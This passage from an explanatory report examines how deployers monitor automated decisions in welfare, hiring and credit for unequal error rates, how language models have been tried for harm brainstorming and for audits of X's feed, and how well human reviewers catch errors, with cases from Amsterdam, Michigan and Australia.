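Here a is 1 if the model wrongly flagged the single parent and 0 if it didn't, and b is defined the same way for the other applicant. The size of the bet, λ, may depend only on earlier cases. If λ is 0.1, her wealth grows by 10% when the model wrongly flags only the single parent and shrinks by 10% when it wrongly flags only the other applicant. Otherwise her wealth stays the same.

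If the two rates are equal, the auditor's gains and losses balance on average however she bets. If she starts with 1 and can't go into debt, her chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, she could stop at 20 and come out ahead on average, so the game would not be fair. She therefore raises the alarm when her wealth reaches 20, which keeps the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks or how long the monitoring lasts.

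The size of the bet affects how soon she gets there. If she always used a λ of 0.5, she would tend to lose money even though the gap between 5% and 4% is real, because each loss halves her wealth and each win adds only half. Chugg and colleagues therefore adjust λ after every pair. With the best λ from the start, about 0.12, she would need roughly 5,100 pairs on average, which would take more than two years at 200 a month. With rates of 10% and 4%, she would need a little over 200 pairs. The test solves the problem of repeated looks, but with so few cases, a small gap can still take years to detect.

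With enough data, the basic test also detects gaps too small to matter, so the researchers offer a version that tolerates gaps up to a chosen size. They tried their methods on credit, census and insurance datasets, not on a live system. Practice may lag behind the theory. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) presents sequential tests as the right foundation for monitoring risk decisions, but evaluates its own method with simple thresholds.

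### What the records leave out

These calculations assume that the deployer learns whether each decision was right. Often it learns this only for people who received a particular decision, a problem known as selective labels. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. Suppose it rejects 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 5% of the accepted borrowers in each group default. If 90 of the rejected applicants in one group would have repaid and only 40 in the other, the bank's records would look the same as if the numbers were equal.

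*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows mathematically that naive solutions to this problem do not guarantee fairness. It proposes predicting the missing outcomes and accounting for the uncertainty of those predictions. The method worked well in partly simulated settings. In a real bank, the predictions would be hardest to trust for the kinds of people the bank has always turned away.

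In fraud control, officials usually learn the truth only about the people they investigate. If they investigate everyone the model flags and nobody else, they can calculate the selection rate, the false discovery rate and the false positive share. They can't calculate the false positive rate or the false negative rate, because they don't know how many of the unflagged people are innocent. This is a practical argument for the measure Amsterdam chose. An office could estimate both missing rates by also investigating a random sample of unflagged applicants, but that means examining the finances of people nobody suspects, and someone has to decide whether the knowledge is worth the intrusion.

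A deployer also cannot calculate a rate for a group if it never recorded who belongs to that group. Some recruitment software companies guess candidates' ethnicity or gender from their names, but the UK's data protection regulator considers these guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias, according to *AI in recruitment* (2026) on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

Other harms never appear in the records. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's immediate outputs from its second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of using it. It argues that finding second-order effects requires observing systems in real use and involving the people affected. The paper is mostly about generative AI, but the distinction also applies to a benefits model. A log can show that a payment was suspended, but not that the recipient lost sleep over it. An employer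 can count the candidates who abandon an online assessment, but someone who hears about unannounced home visits and never applies for welfare leaves no record. Complaints reveal some of these harms.

### What the AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act divides monitoring between the deployer and the developer, which it calls the provider. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, on the European Commission's website for the Act, sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer of a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must ensure that any input data it controls are sufficiently representative, and monitor the system according to the developer's instructions. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, it must inform the developer or distributor and the authorities, and suspend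 use.

Serious incidents must be reported immediately. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes breaches of EU law meant to protect fundamental rights. A deployer whose monitoring reveals unlawful discrimination could therefore have to report it.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires the developer to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for these plans, three months before the duties for uses such as recruitment and benefits begin. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter III, which include Article 26. Article 72 is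 in a different chapter, but the monitoring is meant to check compliance with the postponed requirements, so it can have little effect before they apply.

Neither article specifies which error rates to calculate, for which groups or how often. If the developer's instructions omit group error rates, a deployer may never calculate them. The Digital Omnibus widens the legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias but creates no duty to look for it, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out.

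The rule on logs is also weak. Deployers must keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. A court that deleted its logs after six months could not have compared them with the two-year outcomes in Broward County.

### The British review of automated recruitment

In March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published *Recruitment rewired*, a review of automated hiring. The review draws on evidence from more than 30 employers that volunteered to talk to the ICO between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO did not audit them, and employers that volunteer may well be more careful than most.

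Even so, many employers had not fully assessed whether their hiring outcomes were biased. The ICO's *Key findings* describes the few that regularly reviewed outcomes as outliers. The ICO's chapter *Fairness, bias and discrimination* is more positive, listing dashboards and monthly bias reviews among the good practices that "many employers reported". But that list also includes easier steps, such as asking developers about their own tests, so the account in *Key findings* is more plausible.

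One employer in the review used a chat-based assessment that gave candidates a green, amber or red result. The ICO found no evidence that the employer periodically checked the results for accuracy or bias, or tracked how often human reviewers offered jobs to candidates with red scores. Keeping that count would take little effort and require no demographic data. It would show whether reviewers ever went against the software's recommendation, and the red-scored people they hired would supply some of the missing outcomes.

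The ICO expects employers that automate hiring decisions to test regularly for biased outputs. Its *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) recommends "considering monthly bias reviews" as good practice rather than a legal requirement. It also reports that 16 organisations have committed to act on its recommendations.

A monthly review is more useful when the employer assesses more people. The ICO gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 roles. Suppose half the applicants are women and the company hires 56 men and 44 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.79, just under the American four-fifths threshold, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 27% of the time. Even a full year of hires would therefore be weak evidence of a disparity, and a single month would provide less. The company would learn more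 by comparing men's and women's scores at the automated stage, where it has thousands of candidates.

The ICO examined employers' processes and not what happened to candidates, so its review can't show whether monitoring protected anyone. It is unclear whether any deployer published results from its own continuous monitoring in 2025 or 2026. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) comes close, though it was an independent audit. It used five years of real decisions from a public employment system in operation to compare disparities between groups, across the stages of recruitment and over time. The paper notes that few such systems have been independently evaluated in use. Because the audit relied on past decisions, any disparity it found had already affected the people in the data.

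## Can language models foresee harms or carry out an audit?

Monitoring software measures only what people have set it up to measure. Amsterdam's developers corrected Smart Check for nationality but never tested its results for parents. A longer list of groups to test might have prompted them to do so. A language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, can generate such a list in seconds.

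Researchers have tried language models on three parts of an evaluation: listing possible harms before a system goes into use, choosing which groups and error measures to test, and running the test. The models can add to a team's list of harms and run a large test of a social media feed. It is much less clear that they choose the right things to test.

### From imagined harms to past incidents

The earlier harm-listing tools mostly use a language model to suggest what could go wrong. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes several. AHA!, from 2023, takes a planned use of AI and generates examples of how its failures could hurt different kinds of people. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. The tool in *Farsight* (2024) starts from the instructions a developer is writing for an AI application. It retrieves past incident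 reports with similar wording, then generates possible uses, the people each use might affect and the harms they might suffer. The developer can edit all of these.

In Farsight's user study, 42 participants collected 895 distinct harms. They thought of some themselves and kept others that Farsight had generated. Three raters scored each harm for likelihood and severity on a four-point scale. The harms listed for an email summariser included damage to the AI company's reputation and the possible leak of text from other users' emails. The raters scored the leak 3, 1 and 2 for likelihood. It is easy to add harms to such a list, but someone still has to decide which ones deserve attention.

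RiskLens relies more heavily on real events. It searches 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI failures and controversies, for those most relevant to a new product. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, first reads the description of each product and incident and assigns it a value on eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of application and the intended users. RiskLens then scores each pairing of product and incident:

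score = σ(w₁m₁ + … + w₈m₈ + w₉s + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value on that feature, and 0 otherwise. The term s is the similarity of the two descriptions, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted the weights to 40,000 pairs that GPT-4o had rated for relevance, and set aside another 10,000 rated pairs to check the result. A match on the type of technology adds the most to the sum (1.18), followed by the field of application (1.06), while a match on the intended users adds 0.65. The user sees the five highest-scoring incidents, along with generated scenarios of how something similar could happen in the new product and suggestions for preventing it.

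Tang and colleagues compared this ranking with a simpler one based only on how similar the descriptions were. Asked which of two incidents was more relevant, GPT-4o chose the RiskLens one in 212 of 246 comparisons (86%). But RiskLens was trained on GPT-4o's ratings, which gave it an advantage with GPT-4o as the judge. One of the researchers also judged 50 of the pairs, with a colleague checking, and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. That makes the result more believable, though independent judges would have been better.

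One comparison that RiskLens lost to a simpler search is worrying for anyone evaluating decisions about people. For a business intelligence platform, RiskLens retrieved an incident about ChatGPT using conversations as training data, while the simpler search found the case of naviHealth, whose AI reportedly led to patients losing insurance cover for care they still needed.

The original features also described a product's intended users but not other people it might affect. In a benefits office, the user is the caseworker, so the features would have left out a family that loses its payments. Tang and colleagues addressed this with 13 more features, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, which they derived from the comments of 21 participants who had tried RiskLens, mostly graduate students and researchers. The participants rated their own plans for assessing risks more highly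 after using the tool, but the study had no control group, so how much RiskLens contributed is unknown.

A search of past incidents can find only what someone has reported. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) points out that incident databases draw largely on news coverage, and that some harms become visible only to the people who suffer them. The Dutch tax office adopted its risk model in 2013, and journalists exposed the childcare affair five years later. An incident search in 2013 could not have found the affair, though a search today could warn another tax office.

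### Teams with and without a model

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops with 54 participants to compare lists made with a language model with lists people made alone. Some teams considered a chatbot companion that offers emotional support, and others a system for allocating donor kidneys. Half the teams could ask GPT-4.1 for hints, further ideas, related incidents or help with grouping what they had written. In an earlier version, the model gave ideas unprompted every five to seven minutes, which one participant called "patronising".

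The teams produced these numbers of entries:

| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |

Teams assessing the chatbot with AI help produced 48% more entries than those without it, but only 20% more risks. Many of the extra entries were benefits, which are less useful for finding harms. Raters who didn't take part in the workshops judged the assisted teams' chatbot risks somewhat more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and more severe (3.56 against 3.30), but no more novel. For the kidney system, they judged the assisted teams' risks more specific to that system, but no more plausible or severe. The raters worked in law or AI engineering, so they may not be good judges of transplant risks.

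The comparison is also limited because each combination of system, brainstorming method and AI access had only one team, so one unusually talkative group could account for part of any difference. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the model, so the study measures how a model helps people rather than what it would have found alone.

The kinds of risk are more informative than the totals. Govers and colleagues observed that people identified more systemic and longer-term risks, while the model mostly identified things the AI itself might get wrong. In the Dutch affair, a list like the model's might have included a wrongly high score, but it would have been less likely to include the rule that denied repayment in instalments to parents with large debts, or the officials who didn't explain their accusations.

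Participants with the tool also became less anxious about the chatbot and more comfortable recommending it to a friend (2.74 against 1.97 out of 5). They may have better understood how to reduce the risks, but an exercise meant to find harms should probably not make people like the product more. One participant said that teams under time pressure were "less critical of what the tool said", which is also a problem for officials who work with automated advice.

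A longer list of harms is of little use if nobody reads it. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed that data scientists at a technology organisation mostly ignored the templates for assessing harm. One said she would use them only if the organisation made her. The researchers suspected that familiar stories about biased algorithms no longer held people's attention, so they built a system that generates concrete, severe and surprising ones. In one story, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours.

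Evaluators found 78% of these stories surprising, compared with 35% of those from a plain prompt. In a study with 29 practitioners, those who saw the surprising stories spent ten times as long identifying harms and named five times as many new categories as those who saw the plain ones. Better prompting can evidently make the stories less bland. It also introduces a bias, since a system that selects for surprise will tend to pass over harms that sound dull but can have serious consequences, such as a family losing its childcare benefit over a missing signature.

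### Choosing groups and measures

After listing possible harms, an evaluator has to choose which groups to compare and which errors to count. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Ablation Study of a Fairness Auditing Agentic System for Bias Mitigation*, tested whether a pair of agents could advise on these choices. An agent is a language model that pursues a task using tools such as search. The test case was colorectal cancer in people under 50, which doctors in the United States tend to diagnose later in Black, Hispanic or poorer patients.

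The first agent searches 39 medical articles and summarises who fares worse and why. Seventeen of the articles don't focus on disparities and are included as distractions. The second agent uses this summary and a library of fairness measures to recommend which groups an auditor should compare and which measures to use. If the danger is a missed cancer, for example, it should recommend comparing false negative rates.

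The researchers tried three models, with 8, 20 and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They ran each in three configurations: the model alone, the agents without access to the articles and library, and the agents with access. Each configuration ran 100 times. To score the answers, software converted each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared it with a reference statement that experts had written or reviewed. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. The average scores were:

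| Task and model size | Model alone | Agents without sources | Agents with sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparities, 8 billion | 0.775 | 0.754 | 0.802 |
| Disparities, 20 billion | 0.771 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Disparities, 120 billion | 0.788 | 0.792 | 0.830 |
| Groups and measures, 8 billion | 0.605 | 0.596 | 0.686 |
| Groups and measures, 20 billion | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.725 |
| Groups and measures, 120 billion | 0.713 | 0.729 | 0.733 |

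Access to the articles improved every model's summaries of disparities, but it clearly improved only the smallest model's recommendations, perhaps because the larger models had already learned the standard fairness measures from their training text.

The scores are weak evidence of whether the advice was good. Ionescu and colleagues acknowledge that similarity is only a proxy for correctness. A recommendation to compare false *positive* rates would share most of its words with the reference and might score nearly as well, although it would lead the auditor to check the wrong kind of error. The reference is also slightly redundant. Its recommendations include both "equal opportunity" and "false negative rate parity", which are the same condition, since a model that catches the same share of true cases in each group also misses the same share.

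A more convincing test would be to give the adviser a prediction model with a known bias and check whether the audit it proposes finds the bias. Ionescu and colleagues did not connect their agents to a working cancer model or to patient records, but they suggest doing so as a next step.

In Amsterdam, a language model adviser might well have suggested testing how the system treated parents, and even a mediocre suggestion would have been easy to check. The model could probably also have worked through the city's decision tree for fairness measures. But using the tree also requires knowing whom the city is most concerned about, which no collection of articles can settle because it depends on what the city owes its residents.

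### Simulated users on a live platform

The most ambitious use of language models is to have them carry out the audit. Outside auditors of a social media platform usually can't see its code or data, so they have to observe what it shows users. Recruiting real users is expensive, and auditors can't change a person's age to test its effect. They can instead use sock puppets, which are accounts they control, but older sock puppets follow simple scripts and don't behave much like people.

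Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, had GPT-4o run 1,120 such accounts on the social network X for 24 days around the American election of November 2024. They built 14 personas from census data and a survey-based classification of political views, and assigned 80 accounts to each. GPT-4o read every post together with the persona's description and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

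Within each persona, 20 accounts kept the original profile. Three other groups of 20 each changed one thing that X could see or infer: age, gender or location. The instructions to GPT-4o stayed the same, so the effect of, say, a different age is:

effect = average result with the changed age − average result with the original profile

The accounts browsed both X's algorithmic feed and its chronological feed of posts from followed accounts. Software then classified the posts. Toxic posts were 39% more common in the algorithmic feed, making up about 5.4% of posts compared with about 3.9% in the chronological feed. Right-leaning posts were 23% more common in the algorithmic feed, while the share of left-leaning posts did not differ significantly. The increase in toxic posts was 80% for accounts with left-leaning personas and was not significant for those with right-leaning personas.

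Changing the profile had little effect on average, but the effects differed between personas. Of 252 separate effects, 26 were statistically significant, about twice as many as expected by chance. The researchers sensibly rely on joint tests of all the effects rather than on any single one. An auditor who looked only at the average might have concluded that X ignored age, gender and location.

Morosini and colleagues did not compare the accounts' behaviour with that of real people, though they did check their classifier of political and polarising posts against 200 posts labelled by hand. They argue that the accounts only need to behave consistently with one another and realistically enough to trigger personalisation. If GPT-4o likes too many angry posts, but the excess is the same in both groups, subtracting one group's average from the other's removes it. This argument works well for the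 comparison between profiles but is weaker for the comparison between feeds, because what an account likes affects what X shows it next.

The accounts were also lightly used. The 1,120 accounts recorded a little over 200,000 views in 24 days, or roughly 180 posts each, although the plan was for eight ten-minute sessions a day. Temporary locks interrupted some sessions. The claim that agents are cheaper than people is plausible, but the paper's main text gives no cost for the audit, which needed a GPT-4o call for each post and internet addresses in the right places.

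*AuditAgent* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar tool for recommendation platforms. The tool operates the screen as a person would, so a change in page layout doesn't break it as it would break a script. It simulates users' preferences and looks for filter bubbles, unfair treatment and misuse of data. Su and colleagues say this makes audits more thorough and more faithful to real behaviour. Checking this claim would require a comparison with real users.

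### From feeds to benefits and jobs

Both of these tools audit recommendation feeds, where an auditor can open an account at will and see what it recommends. A benefits office verifies who its applicants are and doesn't show them their risk scores. Sending it hundreds of invented claims would waste officials' time and could well be illegal. An outsider therefore couldn't repeat the X audit on a welfare model without the deployer's cooperation or a legal power to demand a test copy. Morosini and colleagues suggest that regulators could run standard groups of agents to check compliance.

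The paired comparison also works well for scoring models. An auditor can submit the same application twice to a test copy of the model, changing only the applicant's citizenship. If the application is a form, ordinary software can fill in the fields, so this doesn't require a language model. Agents would be more useful for testing the chat-based hiring assessment in the ICO's review, which graded candidates green, amber or red. They could give the same answers in fluent and in halting English and check whether the grade changed.

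Simulation also avoids two problems with monitoring. A welfare office may need years of applications to detect a small gap, but an auditor with a copy of the model could score the same number of invented applications in an afternoon. The auditor would also know which unflagged applicants were honest, which a real office rarely learns.

But the resulting error rates apply to the invented applicants. If real single parents have messier finances than simulated ones, the model may make more mistakes about them than it did in the audit. Changing one field can also miss discrimination that occurs through other fields, such as gaps in employment. And the simulation ends with the score, so it can't show what a suspended payment does to a family.

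### What better models could fix

The case for automation is strongest when an evaluation would otherwise not happen. Ionescu and colleagues note that hospitals are adopting prediction models faster than they can evaluate them, and that a manual review can take months. An agent can repeat the same test after every update, and a small model can run on a good laptop.

Some objections to language models are based on the flaws of particular models. The experiments with people and with X used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which are old as of October 2026. A newer model may know more about kidney allocation, suggest more specific harms and imitate users more convincingly. Researchers would need to repeat the comparisons to find out, but it would be unwise to base the case for human evaluators on GPT-4o's weaknesses.

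Shared blind spots are harder to remove. In RiskLens, GPT-4o described the incidents, rated the training examples and judged the results, so it could have missed the same kind of harm at all three stages. Adding more simulated reviewers may not help. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to answer surveys as cybersecurity professionals. The models answered consistently, but their answers differed systematically from those of real experts and varied less. One part of the study had only six human respondents, and most of the models were already dated. Still, people can easily mistake agreement among ten simulated reviewers for ten independent opinions. The researchers recommend using such answers to try out a survey, not to replace the experts.

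Better models could make some of these errors less often, and models from different developers might catch one another's errors. They still couldn't report a harm that nobody has written down. Giving a model the complaint letters and case notes would help a great deal, but someone first has to grant access to them, and some of the people harmed will never have complained.

Even much better language models would have no standing to speak for the people affected. Amsterdam's Participation Council included people who lived on the benefits in question. A language model told to play a benefit recipient could have written much the same letter that the council sent, perhaps a more persuasive one, but it would have no benefits to lose and the city would have no obligation to answer it.

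## How well do people catch a system's errors?

The usual legal safeguard against a wrong automated decision is a person who can check it. This protects people only if the reviewer can tell a wrong output from a right one and has the power to act on that judgment. Experiments and official records suggest that reviewers often miss errors, though reviewers in at least one office have caught many.

### What the law asks of reviewers

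Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand that a human intervene.

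The word "solely" lets organisations avoid the rule by employing someone to approve whatever the software returns. The EU Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA scored her creditworthiness, and SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply when a benefits official signs off a decision that a score has largely determined.

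The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Act also permits more solely automated decisions than before, provided the person affected can obtain human intervention and contest the result. Much therefore depends on what counts as "meaningful", which the Act leaves largely to regulators, courts and later regulations.

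Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The article does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

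### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. He argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect of them.

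An official who approves every output without scrutiny still technically complies with a ban on solely automated decisions. Discretion helps only if officials override the software when they should, and most of the evidence Green cites suggests that they don't. Police officers in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges do depart from defendants' risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

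The documents that call for meaningful input say reviewers should be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh other information. Green replies that judges are already free to disagree. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

Green also argues that human oversight policies themselves do harm, because an agency can defend a poor system by pointing to the official who checks it. The blame for errors then falls on that official rather than on the managers who bought the software. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although by his own account the technology was wrong 96% of the time. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS,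 a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that COMPAS can't improve sentencing if it isn't allowed to change any sentences.

Green proposes "institutional oversight." Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why the decision suits one, and give evidence that reviewers can do the job it plans to assign them. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the system only after democratic approval. Green would have the agency improve or abandon any algorithm that needs constant correction.

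This puts the burden of proof in the right place. But approval before use can't be enough, since Amsterdam's reweighted model passed its tests and then failed on live applications. Green's reading of the evidence is also somewhat too pessimistic. Much of the research scores people on how well they predict an outcome, such as a new arrest. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant because the defendant would lose his job and home in detention may be following the law, but these studies may still score the decision as a mistake.

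### Experiments with flawed advice

Green and Yiling Chen had run several of the experiments themselves. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they asked people recruited online to predict how risky criminal defendants were, with or without an algorithm's advice. Even with the advice, participants predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they could not judge how accurate the algorithm was. The advice also tended to raise their predictions for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants.

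Green and Chen's *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021) examined decisions as well as predictions. Its 2,140 lay participants decided either whether to release defendants before trial or whether to approve government loans. Seeing a risk score made them give more weight to risk. This shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9% and reduced the loans granted by 8.3%, which counteracted the benefit of more accurate predictions.

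*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender but still reflected their own prejudices. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that staff need guidance on when to override a system's recommendations.

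The result is discouraging but unsurprising, because someone who sees only a few candidates at a time is unlikely to notice a difference between groups.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a later American experiment, found an even stronger effect. In it, 528 people chose among job candidates for 16 occupations. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one race, they chose candidates of that race up to 90% of the time. Some participants followed the recommendations even though they thought them poor. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotypes.

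### Why the same reviewer can help or harm

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. But when people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either.

Arithmetic accounts for part of this. Let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that a reviewer catches, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

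c × e > w × (1 − e)

Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of a system's errors and wrongly overturns 4% of its correct outputs. If the system gets 300 of 1,000 cases wrong, she corrects 120 and introduces 28 new errors, so the total falls to 208. If it gets only 50 wrong, she corrects 20 and introduces 38, so the total rises to 68. At that 5% error rate, she would have to be 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one to keep the number of errors from rising.

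The inequality gives every error the same weight, but errors are seldom equally bad. If the 20 corrections spare honest people a fraud accusation and the 38 new errors let small overpayments through, the office may be right to keep the reviewer. Amsterdam had to make this kind of judgment about false positives.

Human reviewers improved decisions at a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports a family, a tool calculates a risk score from official records, and a call screener decides whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

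*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) covers four years of decisions at a child welfare hotline. If workers had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between Black and white children in the share of reports sent for investigation would have been 20%. The workers reduced it to 9% by considering the whole situation and adjusting for weaknesses they knew the algorithm had.

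The Allegheny results probably differed from the laboratory results because the screeners had more information. They had the caller's account of what was happening to the child, which the score did not use. Participants in an experiment usually see the same few facts as the algorithm, or fewer, so they have little basis for correcting it. The screeners were also experienced staff doing their own job, and they used the tool long enough to learn where it went wrong.

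### Michigan's fraud findings

A re-examination of tens of thousands of official decisions in Michigan gives error rates for software alone and for software combined with an investigator. From October 2013, the state's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to find fraud in benefit claims. *Dynamics of Social Harms in an Algorithmic Context* (Malik, Viljanen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the state had planned for MiDAS to replace 400 employees. People MiDAS wrongly accused lost tax refunds and part of their wages, and some lost their homes.

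MiDAS often issued the fraud finding with no human involved. In other cases it began the process and referred the file to an investigator. After the practice became a scandal, the agency re-examined every finding from the period that nobody had appealed. It gave the results in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

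| How the agency made the finding | Findings re-examined | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that an early, partial check had found 93% of the fraud findings wrong. Claimants whose findings were reversed could still owe money. The agency said that in most of these cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. The percentages are false discovery rates, so they don't show how much real fraud the system missed.

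The error rate in the table is about half as high for cases that investigators handled, but the table can't establish that they caused the difference. MiDAS may have referred a different kind of case to them, and the table includes only accusations that ended in a penalty, leaving out any that investigators dismissed. Suppose 85 of every 100 referred accusations were false. To bring the error rate down to 44%, investigators would have had to dismiss about 73 of the 85 without dismissing any true ones. If only 44 of every 100 were false to begin with, the rate could have been 44% without investigators catching any. Either way, investigators let through about 9,900 false accusations.

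Partway through the re-examination, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 6,872 of the 14,454 findings with staff involvement that it had checked. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that in 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally spread a person's wages evenly over a whole quarter. If a man earned $7,800 in six weeks, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter, averaging would give him $600 of wages in each of the 13 weeks, so he would appear to have worked while claiming to be unemployed. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the method. Australia's Robodebt scheme made much the same mistake by averaging annual income.

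An investigator who applied the agency's method carefully would have confirmed the false accusation. To catch the error, someone had to question the method itself, which is hard for an investigator working through a queue of files. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. A phone call beforehand might have prevented some of those penalties.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, and a court settlement made the change formal, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Staff now have to review every accusation. But a lawyer later told the news site Bridge Michigan that he heard daily from people with problems much like the old ones. Lawyers hear mainly from people with problems, so his account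 doesn't show how common the errors still were.

### Assessors who may not disagree

In Australia's aged-care system, trained assessors gather the evidence but can't correct the result. An assessor asks an older person about their health, mobility and circumstances and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which the government made mandatory in November 2025. One algorithm then sets the level of funding for care at home, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site, explains that assessors can't change the classification even when it conflicts with their clinical judgment. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney also told parliament that assessors have to accept the tool's results.

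The health department received 834 requests for internal review between November and mid-2026, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so if they kept up that pace, well under 1% of the people assessed asked for a review. This share doesn't measure the error rate, because many frail people will never ask for a review.

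The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the federal government, announced an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported it in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). The Ombudsman's report, published on 26 October, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile : en Australie, un algorithme fixe les droits des seniors*, the report includes a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, to whom the system had assigned a wait of ten to eleven months.

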